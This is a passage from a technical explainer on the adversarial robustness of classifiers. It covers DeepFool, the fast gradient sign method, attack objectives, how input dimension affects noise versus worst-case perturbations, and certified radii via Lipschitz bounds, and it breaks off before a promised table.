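1. Compute every rival's margin and gradient difference at the current point.
2. Choose the nearest rival, the one with the smallest $m_j/\|g_j\|_2$.
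3. Take the step $\dfrac{m_j}{\|g_j\|_2^2}\,g_j$, which would produce an exact tie if the logits were affine.
4. If the prediction has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the steps, multiplied by 1.02 because the procedure often ends on the boundary itself. In the running example, the first step, (2/25)(−3, −4) = (−0.24, −0.32), produces a tie between A and C, and the extra 2% makes C the predicted class.

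With two classes, DeepFool amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that it usually needed fewer than three iterations to change the prediction. For ℓ∞ and other norms, they replace the ℓ2 norm in the ratio with the corresponding dual norm and use the best step for the chosen norm.

DeepFool is greedy. It picks the rival class that looks nearest from the current point, so a different sequence of steps might reach a boundary sooner. Any perturbation it finds proves that a flip is possible at that size, so its size is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest flip.

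### The loss gradient as a blend of rivals

Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and never choose a rival. If the predicted class $c$ is also the label, the loss is $L = -\log p_c$, and the formula for the gradient of a log-probability gives

$$\nabla L = \sum_{j\ne c} p_j\,g_j$$

With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the loss gradient is a positive multiple of the gradient difference. The best perturbation is therefore the same for both under any norm.

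With more than two classes, the loss gradient mixes the directions towards all the rivals. Each rival is weighted by its probability, $p_j = p_c e^{-m_j}$, which shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. The nearest-rival rule instead divides each rival's margin by its slope and uses only the direction towards the rival with the smallest ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that, in softmax classifiers, one perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class.

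In the running example, the loss gradient is

$$0.245\,(0,1) + 0.090\,(-3,-4) \approx (-0.270,\,-0.115)$$

This is about 30 degrees from $g_C$. Much of the error comes from B, whose gradient difference partly cancels the second coordinate of C's. The next table compares the smallest perturbation that produces a tie with the one needed when the attacker takes the best step for the loss.

| Budget norm | Smallest perturbation | Using the loss gradient |
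|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.400 | 0.462 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| ℓ1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |

The ℓ∞ step depends only on signs. The loss gradient and $g_C$ both have two negative entries, so they give the same step. The ℓ1 step depends on which entry is largest in magnitude. This is the first entry of the loss gradient but the second entry of $g_C$, so the attacker changes the wrong coordinate.

The classifier's confidence also affects the blend. For example, multiplying all the logits by 10 makes B's probability more than 20,000 times C's. The loss gradient then points almost exactly along (0, 1), towards B, and an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation of 1.0 instead of 0.4. The sign step becomes (−1, 1), which needs an ℓ∞ budget of 1.0 when 0.286 would be enough.

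Recomputing the gradient along the way can correct the direction. With the original logits, if the attacker follows the initial loss gradient until A and C tie, C then has much more weight than B, and the loss gradient is only about 2 degrees from $g_C$.

With the enlarged logits, recomputing the gradient does not help. An attacker who starts at the original input with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 moves to (0, 0.5). B still trails the predicted class there, and the loss gradient still points outwards, so the attack stays at that point. The flip to C, which needed a change of only 0.4, lies on the other side of the original input.

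### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. It applies the ℓ∞ solution to the loss gradient:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

The attack takes one backward pass and one step. It gives the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation for logistic regression, which has two classes and affine log-odds. On a logistic regression classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

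For deeper networks, the method relies on the linear approximation holding over the whole step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% with $\epsilon = 0.1$.

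A change of 0.25 is a quarter of a pixel's full range, so these digits look different. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that MNIST images are nearly black and white and people can still read the changed digits.

They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the formal argument unconvincing and points out that linear classifiers resist adversarial examples on some classes of images. It attributes the problem to class boundaries that lie close to the surface containing the data. The formula for the best linear step is correct under either explanation, because the dispute is about why small distances to a boundary are so common.

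Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how much larger the one-step perturbations were than they needed to be. For the sign method, they chose the smallest $\epsilon$ that fooled a network on 90% of images. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.19% of the image's own length, compared with 4.7% for the sign method. Measuring in ℓ2 puts the sign method at a disadvantage, because its step is designed for ℓ∞. But when they compared both methods in ℓ∞ on four smaller networks, DeepFool's perturbations were still about two to three times smaller. DeepFool also adjusts the size for each image, while the sign method used the same $\epsilon$ throughout, so part of the gap may come from the size of the steps rather than their direction.

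A larger step doesn't always make up for a poor direction. On some datasets, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not fool a network on every image with the sign method, even with a very large $\epsilon$.

Later attacks use projected gradient descent, which takes many small sign steps instead of one large one. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that ordinarily trained networks always have very low accuracy against it.

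Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on its own adversarial examples, which cut its error rate under the sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would withstand a stronger, iterated attack.

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had proposed defences. Most of those papers had tested their defences with projected gradient descent or weaker attacks such as the sign method. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported in all but two cases, and the reduction was more than 10% for 13 classifiers. One of its four attacks uses no gradients, so better gradient steps cannot explain all of the reductions.

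### Comparing attack objectives

An iterated attack still needs an objective whose gradient it can follow. The gradient of cross-entropy combines the gradient differences for all rival classes. The gradient of the margin loss, $\max_{j\ne c} z_j - z_c$, is the gradient difference for whichever rival has the highest logit at the current point. A per-rival attack runs separately for each rival $j$ with the objective $z_j - z_c$ and keeps the best result.

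In an early comparison of seven objectives, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that cross-entropy performed worst, with a threefold difference in quality between it and the best. This was partly because cross-entropy saturates. Its average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example.

Gao and colleagues compared all three objectives using 20 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

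| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Per-rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.27 | 49.13 | 51.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.60 | 74.55 | 76.52 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.89 | 45.08 | 47.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 78.78 | 81.19 | 82.97 |

The order is the same on every dataset, although the differences are modest. A per-rival attack also runs once for each rival, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

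In the running example, an attack using the margin loss can miss a flip. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the prediction can be changed to C, which takes a perturbation of norm only 0.4. But B has the higher logit at the original input, so the attack moves along (0, 1), where it cannot change the prediction to B within the budget and C falls further behind. Starting from a random point helps only if C's logit is already higher than B's there, which is true in about 29% of the disc. A single step along the cross-entropy gradient succeeds because the required step length is 0.462, which is within the budget. A per-rival attack finds the flip when it tries C.

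Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. For affine logits and a convex set of allowed inputs, an attack that targets each rival class separately always finds the best perturbation. An attack that climbs cross-entropy or the margin loss can instead get stuck at a local maximum on the edge of that set, because both losses are convex functions of the input when the logits are affine.

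They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. The per-rival attack found a flip whenever one was possible. An ordinary attack with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time, and 92.39% when only one of the two rival classes could be reached. A good classifier tends to have few rival classes within reach, so the lower figure is more relevant for testing defences.

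Gowal and colleagues tested both attacks on trained networks, giving each the same number of gradient computations. The per-rival attack reduced the accuracy of one well-known CIFAR-10 defence to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for the ordinary attack, and of another to 53.07%, compared with 53.70%. On ImageNet, a network with added denoising layers appeared stronger than the standard version under the ordinary attack, but the two were about equal under the per-rival attack.

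The exception was MNIST, where the ordinary attack reduced a defended network's accuracy to 88.21% and the per-rival attack only to 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear near the data, so their proof does not apply to it. They concluded that extra random starts were a better use of the computation than extra rivals.

Croce and Hein designed an objective that divides the margin loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying every logit by a constant does not change it. In their improved version of projected gradient descent, average robust accuracy across the ℓ∞ defences was 48.53% with this objective, about one percentage point lower than with the margin loss. For classifiers trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of objective made little difference.

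*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) argues that no single objective is best for every network. Switching between objectives during the same attack beat each objective used alone on all 25 ℓ∞ defences tested. The paper's analysis suggests that switching makes the attack visit more distant points within the budget, which gives it more chances to leave a direction that does not lead to a successful attack.

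## Input dimension and random noise

The gap between the effects of worst-case perturbations and random noise usually widens as the input gains coordinates.

### Aligned and random changes

Suppose an attacker can change each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1, and every entry of the gradient difference $g_j$ has magnitude 0.05. Each pixel can add at most 0.005 to the log-ratio between rival $j$ and the predicted class. If every change has the same sign as its gradient entry, the total is 784 × 0.005 = 3.92. If a coin toss decides each sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. About half the draws widen the predicted class's margin.

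For any gradient $g_j$, the aligned total is $\epsilon\|g_j\|_1$ and the standard deviation of the random total is $\epsilon\|g_j\|_2$. Their ratio is $\sqrt d$ if all $d$ entries have the same magnitude, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. A high input dimension therefore creates a large gap only if the gradient is spread over many coordinates.

### Linear or square-root growth

Goodfellow and colleagues made the original argument about dimension in 2014. If a linear classifier's weights have average magnitude $\bar w$, the best ℓ∞ step of size $\epsilon$ changes its score by $\epsilon\,\bar w\,d$, which grows in proportion to $d$ even though the step size stays fixed. They compared this to "accidental steganography", in which the model responds to a faint signal that lines up with its weights even when the image contains much stronger signals. Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective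 on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described the linear explanation as generally accepted, while arguing against it.

The argument treats $\bar w$ as a constant, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that typical weights shrink as the input grows. Engineers usually draw a neuron's initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a similar scale from layer to layer. With $d$ inputs, a typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$, and the attacker's effect is proportional to

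$$\epsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d} = \epsilon\sqrt d$$

Enlarging an image from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels multiplies $d$ by 64. Under the 2014 argument, the attacker's effect should grow 64-fold, but under the corrected one it should grow only eightfold. Random noise with the same change per pixel has about the same effect at both sizes, because the ℓ2 length of the weight vector barely changes.

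The $\sqrt d$ rate also applies to other norms under the budget conversion $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, there is no growth with $d$ at initialisation. The growth comes from letting each additional pixel change as much as the others.

### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the $\sqrt d$ rate for networks of fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU units, under these assumptions:

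- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, a scheme called He initialisation.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and two weights into the same unit are uncorrelated.
- The paths from every input coordinate to the output pass through units with the same numbers of inputs. Fully connected networks satisfy this exactly, and convolutional ones do except near the edges of the image.

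In the proof, a logit's derivative with respect to one input coordinate is a sum over the paths between them. An unblocked path contributes the product of its weights, and a blocked path contributes zero. A fully connected network with hidden layers of $h_1$ and $h_2$ units has $h_1h_2$ such paths, each with an expected squared contribution of $1/(d\,h_1h_2)$. The cross terms average to zero, so the expected square of the derivative is $1/d$. The layer sizes cancel, so neither width nor depth affects the result.

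The gradients of different logits are also uncorrelated at initialisation, so their differences have entries of order $1/\sqrt d$ as well. The largest estimated change in a margin therefore grows with $d$ at the same rate as the largest estimated change in the loss.

Smaller initial weights would shrink the gradients, but the signal would then vanish in a deep network and training would fail. The theorem does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, because the connections that do this have no random weights.

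Average pooling, which replaces a group of $a$ neighbouring values with their mean, also violates the initialisation assumption. Its weights are $1/a$, smaller than the typical random weight of about $1/\sqrt a$, so it shrinks the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each of three ways of reducing the image's resolution. Accuracy was nearly the same for all three, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. The improvement was smaller than the theory predicts, because training made these networks' gradients about ten times as large as at initialisation.

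### Experiments on image size

The assumptions about weights stop holding once training begins, so only experiments can show whether the growth persists. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which increases $d$ without adding information. They trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size, then attacked them with projected gradient descent, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.08% of its range.

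After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the risk of a flipped prediction rose with it. Accuracy on unmodified images did not depend on their size.

Training on adversarial examples made the gradient norm grow more slowly with $\sqrt d$. Larger training perturbations weakened this dependence further, until it disappeared. Accuracy barely changed until the dependence had nearly gone, at a training perturbation of about 0.01% of the pixel range, and then began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and flip risk was then essentially the same for every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels per edge.

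Copied pixels are easy to undo in this way, so another experiment used about 80,000 real photographs in 12 classes, at 256 by 256 pixels, and smaller versions of them. Flip risk depended on image size in much the same way. But adversarial training gave a much better trade-off on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so reducing resolution was not a good defence.

During training, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew with $\sqrt d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to something like their initial gradients away from the training data. This would explain why a theorem about untrained networks predicts the behaviour of trained ones so well, although the experiments don't establish it.

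Other researchers have proved that robustness gets harder to achieve in high dimensions, but their proofs assume things about the data, for example that it lies on concentric spheres. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, whose own explanation depends only on the classifier, object that images don't spread out evenly like this, because neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases.

### The probability that noise flips a prediction

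Suppose each coordinate of $\delta$ is independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The linear estimate $g_j\cdot\delta$ is then Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|g_j\|_2$. Rival $j$ overtakes the predicted class when this estimate exceeds the margin, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_j}{\sigma\|g_j\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The fraction is the estimated ℓ2 distance to the boundary with $j$, measured in units of $\sigma$.

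In the running example with $\sigma = 0.4$, the fraction is 2/(0.4 × 5) = 1 for C and 1/(0.4 × 1) = 2.5 for B, so the probabilities are 0.159 for C and 0.006 for B. An attacker can reach the boundary with C every time, using a perturbation of length 0.4.

The formula does not contain $d$, but Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$. Noise of a fixed length therefore changes each coordinate less as $d$ grows. The next table shows how much longer the noise must be than the worst-case perturbation in a 784-pixel image with affine logits and one rival.

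| Typical noise length ÷ distance to the boundary | Flip probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{-172}$ |
| 10 | 0.0026 |
| 28 | 0.159 |
| 56 | 0.309 |

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the central limit theorem to extend the result from Gaussian noise to other independent noise in high dimensions. The theorem needs many coordinates to contribute to the sum, so the approximation can fail if a few gradient entries dominate.

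### Combining several rivals

With several rival classes, the prediction flips if at least one of them overtakes the predicted class. Adding up each rival's probability of overtaking gives an upper limit on the linearised flip probability, because the sum counts a noise draw twice if two rivals overtake the predicted class.

The probabilities of staying ahead of each rival usually can't be multiplied together, because the events are not independent when every $g_j$ contains the same term, $-\nabla z_c$. When noise lowers the predicted class's logit, that drop reduces its lead over every rival. Even if the logit gradients are perpendicular and equally long, any two gradient differences are 60 degrees apart and the corresponding changes have a correlation of 0.5.

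For two rivals that each overtake with probability 0.159, the combined probability depends on the angle between their gradient differences:

| Angle | Probability that at least one overtakes |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.159 |
| 60° | 0.255 |
| 90° | 0.292 |
| 180° | 0.317 |

In the running example, $g_B$ and $g_C$ are 143 degrees apart. Noise that moves B closer to overtaking A usually moves C further from it, so B and C almost never both overtake A on the same draw. The total flip probability is therefore about 0.165, nearly the sum of the separate probabilities for B and C.

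Han and colleagues give the general formula. For affine logits, the probability that no rival overtakes is

$$\Phi_\Sigma\!\left(\frac{m_j}{\sigma\|g_j\|_2}\ \text{for every } j\ne c\right), \qquad \Sigma_{jk} = \frac{g_j\cdot g_k}{\|g_j\|_2\,\|g_k\|_2}$$

Here $\Phi_\Sigma$ is the cumulative distribution function of a multivariate normal variable with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries are the cosines of the angles between gradient differences. It has no closed form in general, so software estimates it by sampling. The samples have one dimension per rival class rather than one per pixel, which usually makes the estimate much easier to compute.

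### Estimating average-case robustness

Han and colleagues define average-case robustness as the probability that the prediction stays the same under the noise, which is one minus the flip risk for noise. The direct way to measure it is to run the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and count how often the prediction is unchanged. On their small image classifiers, the estimate took about 10,000 copies per input to stabilize.

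The Taylor estimator computes the margins and gradient differences at the original input and puts them into the multivariate formula. The minimum mean-squared error (MMSE) estimator first averages the margins and their gradients over a few noisy copies of the input (five were usually enough), then puts the averages into the same formula. It therefore fits a linear model to the whole region that the noise covers.

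Han and colleagues bound the error of both estimators for quadratic boundaries in very high dimensions. Both bounds increase with the noise level and with the boundary's curvature relative to its slope. The MMSE bound is smaller because averaging accounts for the mean curvature, so the only curvature left in the bound is the amount by which the largest curvature exceeds that mean.

The estimators were tested on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 10,000 noisy copies per image as the reference. On a CIFAR-10 residual network, the MMSE estimator was the most accurate, with the Taylor estimator close behind. Both became less accurate as $\sigma$ increased. For networks trained with a penalty on gradient size, the MMSE estimator stayed accurate at higher noise levels, probably because those networks are closer to linear around each image.

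The main advantage is cost. The runtimes below are for 50 CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 noisy copies | 1 h 41 min 11 s | 19 min 56 s |
| Taylor | 8 s | 2 s |
| MMSE, five copies | 41 s | 6 s |

On the GPU, the Taylor estimator was about 600 times as fast as direct sampling, and the MMSE estimator was about 200 times as fast. The paper's text gives speedups of only 35 and 17 times, which do not match its runtimes.

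Han and colleagues also replace the multivariate function with a formula that needs no sampling, $1/(1+\sum_j e^{-t_j})$, where $t_j = m_j/(\sigma\|g_j\|_2)$. They found it close to the original on their CIFAR-10 network, but in the running example it implies a flip probability of 0.310, nearly twice the correct 0.165.

The classifier's softmax probability was a poor substitute for any of these estimates. It depends on the margins but not on the gradients, so it cannot show how quickly noise closes a margin. In *The Analysis of the Expected Change in the Classification Probability*, Yang, Liu and Bilgic (2023) estimate how much small input changes alter the predicted label's probability on average. Their measure separated robust from fragile predictions even when the classifier was highly confident in all of them.

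### When noise shifts the average output

Zero-mean noise has no average effect on a linear function, but it can shift the average output of a curved one. To second order, the noise changes the average margin by $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of the margin's Hessian. The Taylor estimator omits this shift, but the MMSE estimator includes it by averaging the margins.

*Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) reports such shifts in a large proportion of a language model's internal features. Its bounds on the change in an output therefore have one term for the average shift and another for the spread around it. The shift can move an output towards a decision boundary or away from it, so noise sometimes makes a prediction safer than the linear formula suggests. In the running example, a shift that lowered A's average margin over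 C by 0.4 without changing the spread would raise the probability that C overtakes A from 0.159 to 0.212.

### Theory of random and worst-case distances

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves upper and lower bounds on the ratio of random to worst-case distance for two-class linear classifiers. The paper defines the random distance as the largest length at which noise in a uniformly random direction flips the prediction with at most a chosen probability. For a probability of 1% and 2,500 coordinates, the bounds on the ratio are about 15 and 53, and the Gaussian formula gives about 21.

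An attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace does much better than random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analyze this case in *Robustness of classifiers*. A random $n$-dimensional subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space captures on average a fraction $n/d$ of the gradient's squared length. The steepest slope available to the attacker is therefore about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the full gradient's length, and the distance needed to flip a prediction is about $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the worst-case distance. When $n$ is 1% of $d$, the attacker needs about 10 times the worst-case distance.

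The paper extends this to boundaries with small curvature. For fully random noise, the proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than $5d$ times the distance to the boundary, which is demanding when $d$ is in the thousands. The paper still reports that the estimates were very accurate for deep image classifiers, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, cover other kinds of noise. For uniform noise in an ℓp ball, the ratio between the random and worst-case distances is of order

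$$d^{1/p}\,\frac{\|g\|_q}{\|g\|_2}$$

where $q$ is the dual exponent. If $g$ points in a typical random direction, this is of order $\sqrt d$ for every $p$ above 1. If a classifier uses only one pixel, the ℓ∞ ratio is of order 1 and random noise is almost as damaging as an attack.

They fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier and reused it for VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. The formula closely predicted how much noise was needed to change the predicted class in 1.5% of draws, for all the norms they tested. They estimated VGG-19's worst-case distances with DeepFool, which can overestimate them, so the real gap between random and worst-case noise may be larger than they measured.

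The same theory predicts that a classifier will tolerate coarse rounding of pixel values, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. VGG-19 kept its prediction for most images when pixel values were rounded to only 3 bits. The theory was less accurate when the noise affected only nearly white pixels. For images with many such pixels, the network sometimes withstood more noise than predicted, possibly because white pixels often belong to the background and so have an unusual relationship to the gradient.

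### What a low flip rate leaves open

Under the linear model, we can estimate the distance to the decision boundary from the rate at which random noise flips the prediction. Suppose noise of typical length $r$ flips a 784-pixel image's prediction on 1% of draws, always to the same rival class. The boundary is then about $0.083r$ away, so an attacker needs a perturbation only about a twelfth as long as the noise. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 coordinates, the same flip rate puts the boundary about $0.006r$ away.

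Even zero flips in 10,000 draws is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true flip rate of up to about 0.03%. For the 784-pixel image, this means the boundary could still be only an eighth of the noise length away.

Even this estimate assumes a nearly flat boundary. Random draws would almost never land in a small pocket of a rival class close to the input, but an attacker could still find it. So no number of draws that leave the predicted class unchanged can prove that a flip is impossible. Ruling out such pockets with certainty requires a limit on how much the classifier's output can change near the input.

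## From the linear estimate to a bound on flips

Applying the linearised flip condition, $m_j \le \epsilon\|g_j\|_*$, to every input in a dataset gives an estimate of worst-case flip risk:

$$\Pr_x\left[\min_{j\ne c}\frac{m_j}{\|g_j\|_*}\le\epsilon\right]$$

The estimated flip risk is the share of inputs whose nearest estimated boundary lies within the perturbation budget. With affine logits, this estimate equals the true flip risk if ties count as flips. In a network with hidden layers, it can be too high or too low.

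A curved version of the running example shows both errors. Let $u$ be the distance moved along (−0.6, −0.8), the direction of $g_C$, and suppose that

$$z_C - z_A = -2 + 5u + 5u^2$$

The margin and the gradient difference at the original input are the same as before, so the linear estimate still puts the boundary at 0.4. But C now ties with A at 0.306, so the condition misses a flip when the budget is 0.35. If the last term is $-5u^2$ instead, the expression never rises above −0.75, so C can't overtake A at any distance, but the condition still predicts a flip at 0.4.

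If an attack within the perturbation budget flips the prediction for 40 of 100 images, the flip risk is at least 40%. If we can also prove that no perturbation within the budget flips 35 of the others, the risk is at most 65%. The linearised estimate guarantees neither bound. Turning it into an upper bound requires a certified radius for each input, which is a perturbation size below which a flip is provably impossible. Finding that radius requires information about the gradient away from the input.

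### Correcting for curvature

Suppose the gradient difference changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. A fraction $t$ of the way along a perturbation, it has then changed by at most $Mt\|\delta\|$ in the dual norm. Putting this into the integral formula for the remainder, and applying Hölder's inequality, gives

$$\int_0^1 \big[g_j(x+t\delta)-g_j(x)\big]\cdot\delta\;dt \;\le\; \int_0^1 Mt\,\|\delta\|^2\,dt \;=\; \tfrac12 M\|\delta\|^2$$

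Rival $j$ therefore cannot draw level within the budget while

$$m_j > \epsilon\|g_j\|_* + \tfrac12 M\epsilon^2$$

Solving for $\epsilon$ gives the curvature-corrected radius for that rival:

$$\frac{-\|g_j\|_* + \sqrt{\|g_j\|_*^2 + 2Mm_j}}{M}$$

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, prove this result for networks with smooth units, using the largest norm of the Hessian in a ball around the input as $M$. (CLEVER is a method for estimating robustness by sampling gradients.) If $M$ is valid only inside a ball, the certified radius cannot exceed the ball's radius. Their theorem is stated with the budget norm of the gradient, but the proof correctly uses the dual norm. The two norms are the same for ℓ2, the only norm in their experiments with the certified radius.

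With $M = 10$ for both rivals in the example, the ℓ2 radius is $(-5+\sqrt{65})/10 \approx 0.306$ for C and $(-1+\sqrt{21})/10 \approx 0.358$ for B. The certified radius for the input is the smaller of the two, 0.306. The curved example above reaches a tie at exactly this distance, so no larger radius can follow from the margin, the gradient difference and $M$ alone.

The correction matters most where the gradient is small. If $g_j$ is zero at the input, the linear estimate puts the boundary infinitely far away, while the corrected radius is $\sqrt{2m_j/M}$. For a margin of 1 and $M = 10$, the corrected radius is 0.447.

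### The Hein and Andriushchenko theorem

Hein and Andriushchenko take a different route. They replace the gradient difference at the input with its largest norm anywhere in a ball around the input. Write $G_j(r)$ for that largest norm, measured in the dual norm, when the ball has radius $r$. The proof considers a perturbation $\delta$ that brings rival $j$ level with the predicted class or ahead of it:

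1. The difference $z_j - z_c$ must rise by at least $m_j$ between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Adding up its slopes along the straight line gives $m_j \le \int_0^1 g_j(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\,dt$.
2. By Hölder's inequality, the right-hand side is at most $\|\delta\|\int_0^1\|g_j(x+t\delta)\|_*\,dt$.
3. If $\|\delta\| \le r$, the whole line lies inside the ball, so the remaining integral is at most $G_j(r)$. It follows that $\|\delta\| \ge m_j/G_j(r)$.
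4. Steps 1 to 3 exclude only perturbations of size up to $r$. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of $m_j/G_j(r)$ and $r$.
5. The weakest result over all the rivals holds for the prediction as a whole, and since the argument works for any $r$, we can pick the best one.

The resulting certified radius is

$$\alpha = \max_{r>0}\;\min\left\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{m_j}{G_j(r)},\; r\right\}$$

A larger ball covers more perturbations but may include steeper slopes, which raise the gradient bound. In the example with $M = 10$, the norm of the gradient difference can be as high as $5+10r$ for C and $1+10r$ for B. With $r = 0.1$, the ratios are 0.333 for C and 0.5 for B, but the theorem certifies only 0.1, the radius of the ball. With $r = 0.4$, the ratios fall to 0.222 and 0.2, so the theorem certifies 0.2, the smaller ratio. The best choice is $r = 0.262$, where C's ratio equals $r$.

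| Rival | Linear estimate | Curvature-corrected radius | Theorem, with the same $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.000 | 0.358 | 0.270 |
| C | 0.400 | 0.306 | 0.262 |

The last two columns use the same information and differ because of step 3. If the slope starts at 5 and rises by 10 per unit of distance, its average over a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ is $5+5\epsilon$. The theorem uses the highest slope, $5+10\epsilon$, over the whole distance, which doubles the curvature term from $M\epsilon^2/2$ to $M\epsilon^2$. Stopping at step 2 and keeping the integral would give 0.306 again. Doubling the curvature term can shrink the radius by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$.

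The theorem can also certify a larger radius than the curvature correction when $G_j(r)$ comes from the network itself rather than from $M$. Suppose the norm of $g_C$ stays between 4 and 6 near the input but changes abruptly. $M$ could then be very large and the corrected radius very small, while the theorem still certifies 2/6 = 0.333 against C. At the kinks of a ReLU network, no finite $M$ exists. Hein and Andriushchenko assume continuously differentiable logits, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extend the result to ReLU networks by using the largest one-sided slope in any direction.

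For affine logits, $G_j(r)$ is the same for every $r$, so the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary. If inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, the maximum only has to cover the valid inputs in the ball, which can enlarge the certified radius.

### Why the classes should stay together

It is tempting to bound each logit's gradient separately and add the results, since

$$\|\nabla z_j-\nabla z_c\|_* \le \|\nabla z_j\|_*+\|\nabla z_c\|_*$$

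This is valid but can certify a much smaller radius than necessary. In the original affine example, the gradients of B and A have ℓ2 norms of 1.41 and 1, which sum to 2.41, while their difference has norm 1. The separate bounds therefore certify a distance of only 0.414 against B, whose boundary is at 1.0. Against C they certify 0.365 instead of 0.4. This gap is smaller because the gradients of A and C have no large shared component that cancels in their difference.

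A shared component can make the separate bounds arbitrarily loose. Adding $100\delta_1$ to all three logits changes no probability or prediction, and the gradient difference is still (0, 1). But the gradients of A and B now have norms of about 101 each, so the separate bounds certify only 0.005 against B.

Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz regulariser is a training penalty based on the same principle. It takes the squared norm of the difference between two classes' gradients and sums it over all pairs of classes and all training points. Like the cross-entropy loss, it does not change when the same function is added to every logit.

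### Certified radii in small networks

Using the theorem requires a bound on $G_j(r)$, which is hard to find for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko give a formula for this bound for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units. A perturbation of ℓ2 size $r$ can change a hidden unit's input by at most $r$ times the length of its weight vector. Because the unit's slope increases with its input, this limit determines the highest and lowest possible slopes. The squared norm of the gradient difference is a sum over pairs of units, where each term is a fixed coefficient times the product of the two units' slopes. Using the highest slopes for positive coefficients and the lowest for negative ones gives an upper bound on the sum.

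The method works for more layers in principle, but the computation grows rapidly because it has to handle almost every path through the network separately. The bound is also pessimistic because it doesn't require any single input to produce all the chosen slopes at once.

Their test networks had 1,024 hidden units. They compared radii from the local bound with radii from a global Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope over the entire input space. For each rival class, they computed this constant by multiplying the length of the difference between the two output weight vectors by the largest singular value of the hidden layer's weight matrix. The table shows the average ratio of the global radius to the local one.

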